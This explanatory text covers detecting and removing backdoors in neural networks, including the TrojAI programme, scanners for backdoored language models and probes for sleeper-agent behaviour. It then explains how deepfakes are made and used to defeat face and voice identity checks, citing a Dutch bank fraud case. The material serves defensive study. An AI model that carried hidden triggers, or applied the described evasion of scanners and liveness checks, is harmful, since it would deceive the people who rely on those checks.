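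Searching every label is slow, and stopping early can be misleading. In one case described by Reese and colleagues, the target label's pattern was larger than many others until the fifth round. Models that find objects in a picture are even harder to scan because the search also has to cover each object's location. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, when the time limit was ten minutes. One team cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising locations during the search.

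### With the model alone: reading the weights

A defender can look for signs of tampering in a model's weights instead of looking for a trigger. The usual method is to collect many models, some clean and some with known backdoors, and summarise each one's weights with figures such as the average, the spread and the largest values. A second classifier then learns from these figures to tell the two kinds apart. This is fast and needs no images, but it requires a good collection of example models.

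The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, which makes it harder to detect backdoors from a model's weights. Swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, moves weights to different places in the file without changing the model's answers. A team in the TrojAI programme dealt with this by sorting the weights by size. It measured the effect with the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On small digit classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On one family of pretrained networks that had only been adapted to a new task, it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, presumably because their neurons were already in matching order and sorting discarded that information.

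Backdoors are also harder to find in large networks, which can spread the behaviour over many tiny weight changes. A small network has little spare capacity, so a backdoor has to change its weights noticeably.

### The TrojAI programme

TrojAI, which started in 2020, is the largest test of these methods. It treated the defender as a buyer who receives a finished model and knows nothing about its training. For each round, an evaluation team centred on NIST trained a set of models, about half of them with backdoors. The team released some of the models, labelled as clean or backdoored, and kept the rest secret. Research teams submitted detection programs, which ran on the secret models on machines with no internet access. By the end, the evaluators had made 19,264 models in 27 sets, from tiny malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In later rounds they released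 fewer examples, in some cases one clean model and one backdoored one.

The programme first scored detectors by the probabilities they gave, with a heavy penalty for confident errors. Teams put much effort into adjusting their probabilities to avoid the penalty, so the evaluators switched to AUC as the main measure. The table compares one team's weight analysis with the best listed trigger search in the same rounds.

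| Models | Weight analysis, AUC | Trigger search, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, second round | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Results also depended on who built the detector. In three image rounds, the best trigger search had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.93, while another team's had AUCs between 0.61 and 0.71.

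Reese and colleagues say that false alarms were a persistent problem. Some clean models made many mistakes on one class, which looked like a backdoor, and others had picked up "natural" triggers that nobody planted. One team reduced these errors by checking whether a recovered pattern imitated the normal differences between two classes. If a pattern makes a model classify cats as dogs by adding ordinary dog features, it is probably natural. The check improved the overall accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

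Detectors also tended to work best in the round they were built for. They handled new network designs fairly well but were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Adapting a method from images to text took significant extra work. Some of the programme's own researchers published an attack called GRASP, which changes a model's behaviour near its trigger so that gradient-based searches miss the trigger.

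Even with the same AUC, a detector's alarms would be less reliable in ordinary use, where backdoors are probably much rarer. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. When half of the models have backdoors, as in the programme, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. A buyer who rejected every flagged model would then reject more than 100 clean models for each backdoored one.

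Reese and colleagues also describe trying the programme's detectors on models from public repositories and finding no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is useful evidence about crude backdoors but weaker evidence about careful ones, because the detectors had trouble with unfamiliar models.

### Scanning language models

Searching for a trigger is much harder in text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers, and a search can't move gradually from one word to another. BAIT, the scanner that won TrojAI's first language-model round, instead searches for the output the attacker wants.

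Suppose a backdoor makes a model answer "Click this link for more information" whenever the trigger appears. During poisoned training, the model learns to link the trigger to the sentence, and also learns that each word of the sentence follows the one before. The scanner can use the links between the words without knowing the trigger. It takes a set of ordinary requests, puts one candidate token at the start of each answer, and records how much probability the model gives to the same next token across all the requests. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary. If the model continues some starting token into a whole sentence with very high probability, whatever the request, the scanner reports a backdoor.

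The BAIT paper reports an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, about half of them backdoored, compared with 0.61 for five earlier methods. In the TrojAI round, BAIT scored 1.00, though on only 12 models. The method assumes that the attacker wants one fixed piece of text. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code or describe a politician unfairly can produce different words each time, so there may be no fixed text to recover. Because the scanner tries every starting token, a clean model that has memorised a stock phrase might also trigger a false alarm.

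This is why Reese and colleagues report perfect scores but still regard large language models as an unsolved problem. The triggers and responses in that round were fixed strings, and all of the official backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the four best detectors, each with a perfect score, on 12 models whose triggers worked less often, the results varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. But in an earlier round of smaller question-answering models, weak backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

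Another option is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values as the model processes a request. The TrojAI evaluators averaged these values separately for requests that set off a backdoor and requests that didn't, then used the difference between the averages as a direction. A new request whose values lie far along that direction is suspicious. Across 40 language models, the best probe for each backdoor had a median AUC of 0.993, and the signal usually appeared by about the fourth of 32 layers. The average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's text came straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

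These probes were trained on examples that contained the real trigger, so a buyer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't build them. They do show that the model represents the backdoor internally. Halloran and Bhatt cite earlier work in which probes detected sleeper-agent behaviour, and a later study that found such detection brittle and heavily dependent on how much of the training data was poisoned.

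### Testing inputs during use

A defender who can't rule out a backdoor in the model can still check each input for a trigger. STRIP, a method from 2019, blends the suspect picture with many clean ones and checks how the predictions change. Blending a normal picture of a dog with one of a ship should make the network's prediction uncertain. If the dog picture contains a trigger for "bird", the network may keep predicting "bird" whatever the other picture shows.

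Entropy measures this confusion as the sum of −p · log₂ p over all the labels, where p is each label's probability. If the network gives "bird" 0.98 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other labels, the entropy is about 0.2 bits. If it gives "dog" and "ship" 0.4 each and spreads the rest evenly over eight labels, the entropy is about 2.1 bits. The defender averages the entropy over all the blends and rejects pictures whose average is too low.

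The cut-off determines how many honest users the system turns away. On Anna's lock, a setting that rejects 1% of clean pictures would refuse Anna or Ben about once in 100 attempts. Abbasi and colleagues add that such tests slow the system down, and that an attacker can evade them with triggers that depend on the picture or survive changes to it.

A TrojAI team trained a network to make this decision by comparing the model's internal values for a new picture with those for reference pictures. It judged 81% of inputs correctly with a single reference picture and 90% with 300. The network learned from models with known backdoors, so it might do worse against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

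### Backdoors that nobody can detect

All of these methods assume that a backdoor leaves some trace. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a backdoor need not leave one, if certain standard problems in cryptography are as hard as researchers believe.

Their first result concerns a defender who can only query the model. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. Suppose a dishonest manufacturer adds a signature check to Anna's lock. The check reads the faintest details of the picture, such as the last bit of each pixel, and tests whether they form a valid signature for the rest of it. If they do, the lock opens; otherwise, the ordinary classifier decides. The manufacturer can invisibly alter any photograph so that it passes. A tester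 without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one picture on which the altered lock and an honest one disagree. Watching someone use the backdoor doesn't help either, because the signature is valid only for that one picture.

A tester who can read the lock's program might notice the extra check. The second result covers a defender who sees everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple models. Their first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker replaces these with numbers that look random but hide a secret pattern, then trains the rest of the model as usual. Telling the replacements from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers think is infeasible.

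The theorem shows that some backdoors escape every efficient test, which rules out a general certificate, based only on examining the model, that a model from an untrusted maker has no backdoor. Scanners may still be useful because the theorem doesn't show that the backdoors people actually plant are undetectable. A backdoor triggered by a black square in the corner of an image, for example, has none of this protection. The full-access result also doesn't cover deep networks trained in the ordinary way. These constructions require control of the model or its random numbers, so an attacker who can only add images to a dataset can't use them.

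A defender may also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. In the lock example, adding a little random noise to each picture would scramble the last bits and spoil the signature, although an attacker could hide the signature in details that survive the noise. Reese and colleagues say this work encouraged their programme's shift towards removing backdoors.

### Removing a backdoor

The simple classifier from the earlier section shows why removal is difficult. Training raised the trigger's weight w to 10, and retraining on clean pictures leaves it there, because their slope for w is 0. If the owner recovers the trigger with a method like Neural Cleanse, he can stamp it on pictures of dogs, label them correctly and retrain on them. The model gives "bird" a probability of about 0.98 on these pictures, so the slope for w is about +0.98 and training pushes w down strongly. In real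 networks, clean retraining does remove some of a backdoor, but much less reliably than retraining with the trigger.

An owner who doesn't know the trigger can try pruning. Neurons that respond mainly to the trigger are mostly inactive on clean images, so the owner removes the least active neurons until accuracy on clean images starts to drop. An attacker who expects this can train the backdoor into neurons that clean images also activate. *Fine-Pruning* therefore adds retraining on clean data, which changes the remaining neurons.

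Selective amnesia, a method from a TrojAI team, is a more drastic way to remove a backdoor. The owner first retrains the model on clean pictures with random labels until it forgets both its real task and the backdoor. The owner then teaches it the real task again with a small set of correctly labelled pictures. Those pictures contain no trigger, so this training doesn't teach the model the backdoor again.

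TrojAI scored repairs by what it called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (accuracy after / accuracy before).

If a repair cuts an attack's success rate from 98% to 10% and clean accuracy from 93.4% to 91%, its fidelity is 0.898 × 0.974, or about 0.87. In the image round, simple weight pruning scored 0.52 and left clean models with 51% accuracy. The network that compares internal values scored 0.79 when it rejected suspicious pictures. It scored higher when it corrected the model's internal values instead, though Reese and colleagues give that score as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another.

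Language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked about 66% of the time after the repair. That score overstates how well the method worked, because clean models count as perfect if their abilities don't change. They seem to have made up nine of the 21 test models, so doing nothing would have scored about 0.43. Another entry cut the triggers' success rate to 40%, but its models then scored 25% on a test with four choices per question, the same as guessing.

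Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely. Repairing a model that has no backdoor usually makes it slightly worse.

### Knowing where data and models come from

Since neither scanning nor repair is reliable, buyers also need to know who made a model and whether anyone has changed it. The simplest check is a cryptographic hash, like those proposed for web datasets. If the maker publishes a hash of the weights file, buyers can hash their download and compare the two. A digital signature also links the file to the maker's key, so an impostor who uploads a model under a similar name can't forge the maker's signature. Buyers can also compare the network's design with the published one, which exposes backdoors built into the structure instead of the weights.

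These checks show that a file is the one its maker released, but not that the maker was honest or that the training data was clean. To deal with poisoned data, the maker has to record which sources went into each model and when, so that if a source turns out to be poisoned, somebody can trace the affected models and retrain them without it.

Records also depend on the security of the computers that hold them. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company Wiz got access to customers' private AI files on a platform run by the software company SAP, and to private models on Hugging Face. An attacker with the same access might have been able to replace a model before its owner signed it. Insiders are harder to stop because they have legitimate access. According to a Chinese news report, an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, sabotaged the training of a model by changing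 its code. Limiting each person's access and regularly rebuilding training machines from a trusted copy would make such tampering harder to carry out and less likely to last.

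## How deepfakes are made

A deepfake is made by a generator, a neural network that outputs pictures or sound instead of labels. *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026) groups fake videos by whether the maker changes the person's identity, the facial movement or the whole picture. Matching lips to speech is a special case of changing facial movement.

| Kind of fake | What comes from recordings of Anna | What comes from elsewhere |
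|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Her facial features | Expression, pose and background, from a video of somebody else |
| Animated photo | Her face and usually the background | Movement, from a video of somebody else |
| Lip matching | A photo or video of her | Mouth movement, computed from a speech recording |
| Whole scene | Nothing, or a reference picture | Everything else, often computed from a written description |

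### One encoder, two decoders

The original deepfake technique swaps faces with an autoencoder, a network in two halves. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from the code. As the survey *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026) explains, the technique uses one encoder E for both people but a separate decoder for each. With D_A for Anna and D_B for the burglar, training minimises the reconstruction loss

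average over Anna's pictures of ‖D_A(E(x)) − x‖² + average over the burglar's pictures of ‖D_B(E(x)) − x‖²,

where ‖…‖² adds up the squared differences between all the pixels of the two pictures. To make the fake, the burglar takes a frame x of himself and computes D_A(E(x)). The encoder is the usual one, but the decoder is Anna's.

Suppose a picture consists of only two numbers, one for identity (+1 for Anna, −1 for the burglar) and one for how broadly the person smiles. The encoder can keep just the smile, because each decoder produces pictures of only one person and can fill in the identity. Anna's decoder turns a code of 0.7 into (+1, 0.7), and the burglar's turns it into (−1, 0.7). Each decoder rebuilds its own person's pictures perfectly. If the encoder reduces the burglar's frame (−1, 0.7) to 0.7 and that code goes through Anna's decoder, the result is (+1, 0.7), which is Anna with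 the burglar's smile.

The loss alone doesn't guarantee that the encoder represents a smile the same way for both faces. It could store the burglar's smiles with the sign reversed, and his decoder could undo the reversal. The loss would still be zero, but the swap would turn his smile into Anna's frown. The method works in practice, probably because the code is short and one encoder handles both faces, which makes it simpler to encode smiles the same way for everyone.

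The training data for a face swap can't include the correct result, because nobody has a photograph of one person with another person's exact expression and surroundings. *Learning Disentangled Representation for One-shot Progressive Face Swapping* (2022) gives this as the reason its method is also trained to rebuild the original pictures.

The shared-encoder method needs many pictures of both people and separate training for each pair. According to *FlowFace* (2022), most later methods instead use a ready-made face-recognition model to describe the source face as a list of numbers, and a second encoder to capture the expression, pose and lighting of the face being replaced. One trained network can then swap faces it has never seen, sometimes from a single photo. During training, an extra loss compares the recognition numbers of the result with those of the source and rewards close matches,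 which is much the same comparison that a commercial face lock makes.

Many swaps also leave a trace at the edge of the face, where the program blends the new face into the old frame. The colour, sharpness or noise may not quite match on the two sides.

### Generator against discriminator

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture, and the discriminator D outputs the probability that a picture is a real photograph. The discriminator's training maximises

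average of ln D(real picture) + average of ln(1 − D(G(z))),

while the generator's training minimises the second term. The slopes run back through the discriminator to the pixels, as in an evasion attack, and from there to the generator's weights. The attacker in an evasion attack alters one picture, but here training alters the network that makes all of them.

Suppose that a certain picture turns up with frequency p among the real photographs and q among the generated ones. The discriminator's share of the total for that picture is p ln D + q ln(1 − D), which is highest when

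D = p / (p + q).

If a picture is three times as common among real photographs as among generated ones, the discriminator's best output is 0.75, and the generator can improve by making more pictures like it. Once the two frequencies match for every picture, the best output is 0.5, and the discriminator can do no better than guess.

The two families can also be combined. *Swapped Face Detection using Deep Learning and Subjective Assessment* (2019) describes a version of the shared-encoder method in which the autoencoder is the generator and a discriminator checks whether each face is real or swapped.

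A GAN makes a picture in a single pass, so it is fast. Like many other image generators, it usually starts with a small grid of values and enlarges it in stages. Each enlargement copies or spreads each value over neighbouring pixels, so those pixels are related in ways that a camera's pixels usually aren't. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026), a paper from a company that makes a detector, lists these enlargement traces among the signals that detectors use.

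### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Diffusion models, the basis of many newer image and video generators, learn to repair damaged pictures. During training, a program mixes a picture x with random noise n, which follows a bell curve:

xₐ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n,

where a runs from 1 (a clean picture) to 0 (pure noise). The network N sees the noisy picture and the value of a, and has to predict the noise. The training loss is

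average of ‖n − N(xₐ, a)‖².

A pixel might have the value 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. If a = 0.64 and the noise is −0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the network predicts noise of −0.4, its squared error is 0.01 and the implied original value is (0.18 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.8 ≈ 0.53, close to the actual 0.6.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes some of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats the process. A single step would give a blur, because thousands of different pictures could lie underneath when noise covers almost everything, and training with squared error teaches the network to predict their average. Each small step rules out some of these pictures. A written description can steer the process if the network is trained on pictures with captions.

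Flow matching, a newer training method, trains the network to predict x − n, the direction from the noise n to the picture x, at points along the straight line between them. *Avatar V* (2026), which presents a generator of talking people, calls it a practical alternative to the older objective.

Diffusion models can also swap faces. *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes methods that do this by inpainting, or filling in a missing part of a picture. The program removes the face from a frame, and the model fills the gap with a face that looks like Anna's and matches the surroundings.

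The repeated steps need a lot of computing, so many video generators work on a compressed version of the video and decompress it at the end. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) cites one that compresses video 192-fold and makes a five-second clip in two seconds on one data-centre processor.

Diffusion models leave their own kind of trace in the pictures they make. An investigator can add noise to a suspect picture, have a diffusion model remove it, and measure how much the picture has changed. Pictures made by a diffusion model tend to change less than photographs do. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) note in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* that face swaps, animated faces, edited faces and fully synthetic faces leave substantially different traces, so a detector trained on one kind may miss the others.

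### Moving a photo and matching lips

A common method of animating a photo of Anna starts by finding points on her face and on the face in a "driving" video, such as one of the burglar turning his head. It measures how the points in the video move from frame to frame and shifts the matching regions of Anna's photo in the same way. The generator then fills in whatever the photo doesn't show, such as her teeth or the far side of her head. One photo can be enough, but the filled-in parts are guesses and may look wrong to people who know her.

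Lip matching generates mouth movements from speech audio. *Why Fake?* (2026) describes an early method that trained the generator against a second network, which checked whether the mouth and the speech were in sync. Later methods also compute head movements from the speech, and the newest use diffusion to generate the whole speaking person. A mouth that doesn't fully close on a "p" or a "b" can be a sign of a fake.

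### Cloning a voice

A typical voice-cloning system has two parts. A voice encoder, trained on recordings of many people, turns a recording into a list of numbers that is similar for two recordings of the same person and different for two people. This list is the voice summary. A speech generator then takes a text and a voice summary and outputs sound. During training it receives the transcript of a real recording together with the speaker's summary, and has to reproduce the recording. Because the speaker keeps changing, the generator learns to take the words from the text and the voice from the summary. (Some systems have no separate summary and treat the sample as the start of a recording for the model to continue.)

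A short sample can be enough to clone a voice because the generator has already learned pronunciation and rhythm from other people, and needs the sample only to identify which voice to use. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month cloned each of 220 speakers from two recordings. The clips used in the study averaged about five seconds, so each speaker's sample was probably around ten seconds long. A short sample can't show how the speaker sounds when angry or tired, so the generator has to estimate this.

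### Live use

A deepfake used in a live call has to be generated in real time. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (2026) describes a diffusion face swap that processes video as a stream on one consumer graphics card. A streaming generator produces each new stretch of video from its own earlier output, so small errors can accumulate until the face visibly degrades. The researchers reduced this degradation by having the model continue from its own output during training too.

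A fully automatic caller takes longer to reply. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) recorded 200 video calls between people and AI characters with synthetic faces and voices. Each character had to transcribe what the person said, write an answer with a language model and turn it into speech. The characters took an average of 3.79 seconds to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second between people talking face to face. A burglar who answers Ben himself and only changes his face or voice avoids the part of the delay caused by the language model.

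### Can people tell?

People's ability to spot fake faces ranges from worse than guessing to quite good. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, showed people real photographs and faces made by a GAN. Two groups of about 60 ordinary participants recognised only 30% and 31% of the fakes, while 63 "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, caught 41%. About five minutes of training in spotting flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth helped ordinary participants and super-recognisers by similar amounts. People may mistake these faces for real ones because GANs produce too many faces with average features, which people find familiar.

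The 1,664 participants in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) did much better, judging correctly 85.2% of the time whether a portrait was a real photograph or AI-generated. The fakes came from two commercial generators of July 2025 and made up two thirds of the pool, so always answering "AI" would have scored about 67%, which makes the result less impressive than it would be with an even split. The generators may also have had a recognisable style, since many participants said they looked for a painting-like appearance. On phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points for each year of age. The decline was less than half as steep on computers, but few older participants used them.

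Other results fall between these. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on real faces and fakes made by a diffusion model. Participants saw each face for less than three seconds and judged 65.5% correctly. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports 54% for portraits. These results vary too much for any single figure to describe how well people detect fake faces. The differences probably depend mostly on the generator and how the researchers chose the pictures.

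Voices seem harder to judge than faces. Participants in the study by Ivory and colleagues were right about only 54.0% of voices. Their confidence predicted almost nothing about whether they were right about a voice, and was a slightly better guide for faces. Skill with faces did not reliably predict skill with voices. People who said they listened for breathing did a little better, while those who relied on the melody of the speech did not.

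In the 2025 voice study, 300 listeners identified 60.8% of the clones as AI and 67.4% of the real voices as real. Another 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices might be synthetic. They took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, compared with a typical 11% for two different people with similar voices. The second experiment is closer to Ben's situation when he answers the phone, although he knows Anna's voice and the listeners didn't know the speakers.

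*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports that listeners were 37.5% accurate at telling AI voices from human ones in recordings of scam calls, but the study had just 22 participants. They could barely tell the two apart, and someone who can't would score about 50% if half the clips were fake. The lower score may therefore come from an uneven mix of clips and a habit of answering "human".

In several tests, people's accuracy at telling AI-generated videos from human-made ones was around 60%. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 Americans watched silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them from generators available in late 2025, and classified 62.5% correctly. On average, they predicted their own scores accurately but overrated themselves compared with other people. Those who were too certain about individual clips were more likely to call videos human-made and more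 willing to share them.

Sarfraz and colleagues found that 87 people could tell real videos from fake ones with 60% accuracy. Viewers recognised as fake 79% of clips generated from a still picture, but only 43% of those generated from a text description. Each kind had only six clips, and the researchers mostly used a different generator for each kind, so the gap may reflect the generators as much as the method. Viewers also called about half of the real nature scenes fake.

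Generated videos are easier to spot beside real ones. *Avatar V* reports that raters shown a real video next to a generated version of it picked the real one 77.8% of the time. At least one of three raters was wrong in 61.1% of cases, which is not far above the roughly 53% expected if three raters, each right 77.8% of the time, judged independently.

People were best at detecting AI in the live calls with AI characters. Nobody had told them they would be talking to an AI, but 80.5% said afterwards they had realised it within ten seconds, and 1% never did. The signs they mentioned most often were unnatural movement and the sound of the voice. The characters were stock ones that nobody in the study knew, and they ran without human help, so the result is weak evidence of how well Ben would detect a person using Anna's face or voice on a call.

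## Deepfakes used against face and voice checks

When someone opens a bank account from home, software usually checks whether the face on the screen is theirs. ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, asks for a scan of an identity document and a selfie. A customer complained that this invaded his privacy, but Kifid (2025), the Dutch body for financial disputes, found that the bank had a legitimate interest in asking for them and rejected his claim.

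### From passport photo to yes or no

A typical remote check has four steps:

1. Anna photographs her passport. Software looks for signs of forgery, for instance by comparing the printed details with the coded lines at the bottom of the page.
2. She takes a selfie or a short video.
3. A liveness check looks for signs that the camera saw a screen or a sheet of paper. Some versions also ask her to turn her head.
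4. A face-recognition network turns the passport portrait and the selfie into two lists of numbers and compares them.

The comparison in the last step produces a similarity score. If a is the list for the portrait and b the list for the selfie,

s = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the length of the list treated as an arrow. The score is 1 if both arrows point the same way and close to 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. The bank accepts Anna if s is above a threshold.

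The system can make two kinds of mistake: a false match, where it accepts pictures of two different people as one person, and a false rejection (or "false non-match"), where it fails to match two pictures of the same person. In a made-up system, scores follow a bell curve centered on 0 for two strangers and another centered on 0.62 for two pictures of one person, each with a standard deviation of 0.1.

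| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 in 740 | 0.07% |
| 0.38 | 1 in 13,800 | 0.8% |
| 0.46 | 1 in 473,000 | 5.5% |

Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more customers. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) set rules for US federal agencies. The volume on identity checks requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and a false rejection rate of 1 in 100 or better. Only the middle row meets both requirements.

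The threshold also has to work for every demographic group. NIST requires one fixed threshold and allows no group's error rate to be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. A small difference in scores can push a group past that limit. If one group's scores averaged 0.60 instead of 0.62, its false rejection rate at the middle threshold would rise from 0.8% to 1.4%, about 70% worse.

The false match rate describes strangers who happen to look alike, so these figures don't cover deepfakes. Face-swap models are often trained to match the victim's recognition numbers closely, so a good fake scores about as high as the victim would. Suppose fakes of Anna average 0.55, again with a standard deviation of 0.1. The middle threshold would accept 96% of them, and the highest would accept 82% while also refusing one honest customer in 18. A stricter threshold is therefore a poor defence, and the system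 has to detect the fake at another step.

The document check is a weak barrier by itself. NIST lets automated document software accept up to 10% of forged documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. A system that barely met the limits for documents and faces would reject about 11% of honest applicants at one step or the other. Its owner would need a fallback, such as a video call with an employee, which fraudsters could also use.

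### Fakes in front of the camera and behind it

A presentation attack tries to fool a face check by putting a mask, a printed photo or a video on a screen in front of the camera instead of a living person's face. Liveness checks are designed to detect these attacks, and can look for a screen's pixel grid, the flatness of paper, or light reflecting differently off a mask than off skin. NIST requires that fewer than 7% of such attacks succeed in testing.

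An injection attack replaces the camera's output, so the system can no longer assume that the picture came from the camera. There is no screen or mask to detect, because nothing was held up to the camera. A liveness check can still help, since the false video has to look alive, and NIST says that it makes the attack harder. But a system's 7% test result comes from objects held up to a camera, so it may be a poor guide to how the system handles injected video. Asking the applicant to turn his head helps less than it used to, because a live face swap follows the attacker's movements.

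Voice checks work in a similar way. The bank stores a summary of the customer's voice, computes another during each call and compares the two. Over an ordinary phone line, the bank receives only sound and no information about the microphone, so it may be unable to tell whether a caller is holding a loudspeaker to the phone or feeding a file into the call. Some systems ask the caller to repeat a random phrase, which defeats an old recording but not a cloned voice.

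### What researchers' tests measured

In *Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?*, Tariq, Jeon and Woo (2021) tested deepfakes on the celebrity-recognition features of commercial services from companies including Microsoft and Amazon. In the worst case, a service identified a fake as the celebrity it imitated 78.0% of the time, and as some celebrity 99.9% of the time. Picking the closest face from a list of celebrities is easier to fool than comparing a selfie with a passport, and celebrities have plenty of footage for training deepfakes. The study did not include liveness checks.

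*Seeing is Living?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested deepfakes against liveness-checking services that cloud companies sold to other businesses. Most of the services had no defence against deepfakes. The defences that did exist were inconsistent, and could catch a high-quality fake but miss a low-quality one, possibly because the cruder fakes left traces that the detectors had not been trained on.

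In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, Kassis and Hengartner (2023) attacked voice authentication systems that pair a speaker comparison with a detector of synthetic speech. They started with synthetic speech in the victim's voice and computed a small change to the audio that would fool both parts at once, combining a deepfake with an adaptive evasion attack. The attack succeeded up to 82% of the time without access to the target's weights.

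The percentages from all three studies can't be applied to a bank's system in 2026, because deepfake generators have improved a great deal since 2023 and the services have presumably changed too.

A more recent test comes from iProov, a company that sells face checks. Its red team used a face swap and a substituted camera feed to pass a mobile identity check, including its liveness check, under a false identity. The attack was run in a test environment (SecurityBrief New Zealand, 2025), and MITRE added it to its ATLAS catalogue in December 2025. iProov (2025) described its red team's work as informing others about "realistic threats". The exercise shows that the attack can work, but not how often it works or whether criminals use it.

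iProov also has a reason to describe the threat as large. Fintech News Singapore quotes its chief scientific officer on an "explosion in attack vectors" over the previous 12 months. That refers to methods of attack, which can multiply without any rise in successful fraud. Security companies' counts of attacks need the same caution. A company sees only its own customers and counts only what it detects, so its total can rise because it has signed up more banks or improved its detector.

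### Criminal cases

Two other ATLAS records describe attacks by criminals. In one, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, attackers used a generated video to pass a tax system's face check as the victim, then used the account to send invoices to supposed clients. In the other, somebody used a purpose-built tool to create a selfie video that matched the face on an identity document, then opened an account under that false identity. The second record is based on a security company's October 2024 report, so it too comes from an interested party.

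In May 2024, the Dutch finance minister told parliament in a written answer that a face-recognition fraud then in the news had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën*, 2024). A year later, ABN AMRO was investigating a face-recognition fraud.

The ABN AMRO case is unusually well documented because it went to trial. According to the prosecution, as reported by the Dutch security news site Security.NL, the bank began investigating in May 2025 after an internal alert. Somebody had opened an account with a copy of a woman's passport and a selfie of a man. The bank went to the police, who arrested a man from Amsterdam that December.

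He had collected some of the identity documents by advertising an Amsterdam flat on Marktplaats, a Dutch classifieds site, and asking would-be tenants for copies of their papers. At the hearing in March 2026, he denied knowing about any deepfakes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had controlled his computer remotely and made the images. In a written statement, he admitted knowing of the crimes, but only from late September 2025.

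The court therefore postponed its verdict and gave prosecutors up to three months to establish when and how the files had reached his phone, according to Security.NL's *Rechtbank wil extra onderzoek naar oplichting van bank met deepfake-technologie*.

The Amsterdam court then convicted him and sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, as Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026) reported on June 17. The court counted 47 opened accounts, one more than the prosecution had charged. It also ordered him to pay the bank just over €13,000, about twice what prosecutors had asked for in March.

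Security.NL quotes the judgment at some length. The court found that he had manipulated pictures in several ways:

- He submitted selfies that combined his own face with the face on the identity document.
- He pasted another photo of the real person onto the document, taken from social media or an earlier data leak.
- He replaced the portrait on the document with a mixture of that person's face and his own.

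The face shape and width, hair and beard in the pictures matched his. Investigators recognised the backgrounds as places in Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands where he had stayed, and he did not deny being the man in the photos. His phone held pictures of 39 identity documents and of bank cards, and a method for getting past a commercial identity-verification product. He had also asked ChatGPT about getting round banks' checks. Others used the accounts for fraud in which callers pose as a bank's help desk, and some victims lost money.

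A mixture of two faces can match both people because the threshold for a match is low. If two strangers' lists of numbers are arrows at right angles, an arrow halfway between them has a similarity of 1/√2, about 0.71, with each, which is far above any threshold in the table. Real networks don't combine faces this neatly, so a real mixture would probably score lower, but it could score much lower and still pass. A mixture may also look like a man to a person and still score well against a woman's passport portrait. That might be how the pair that gave him away passed the check, though the court reports don't explain it.

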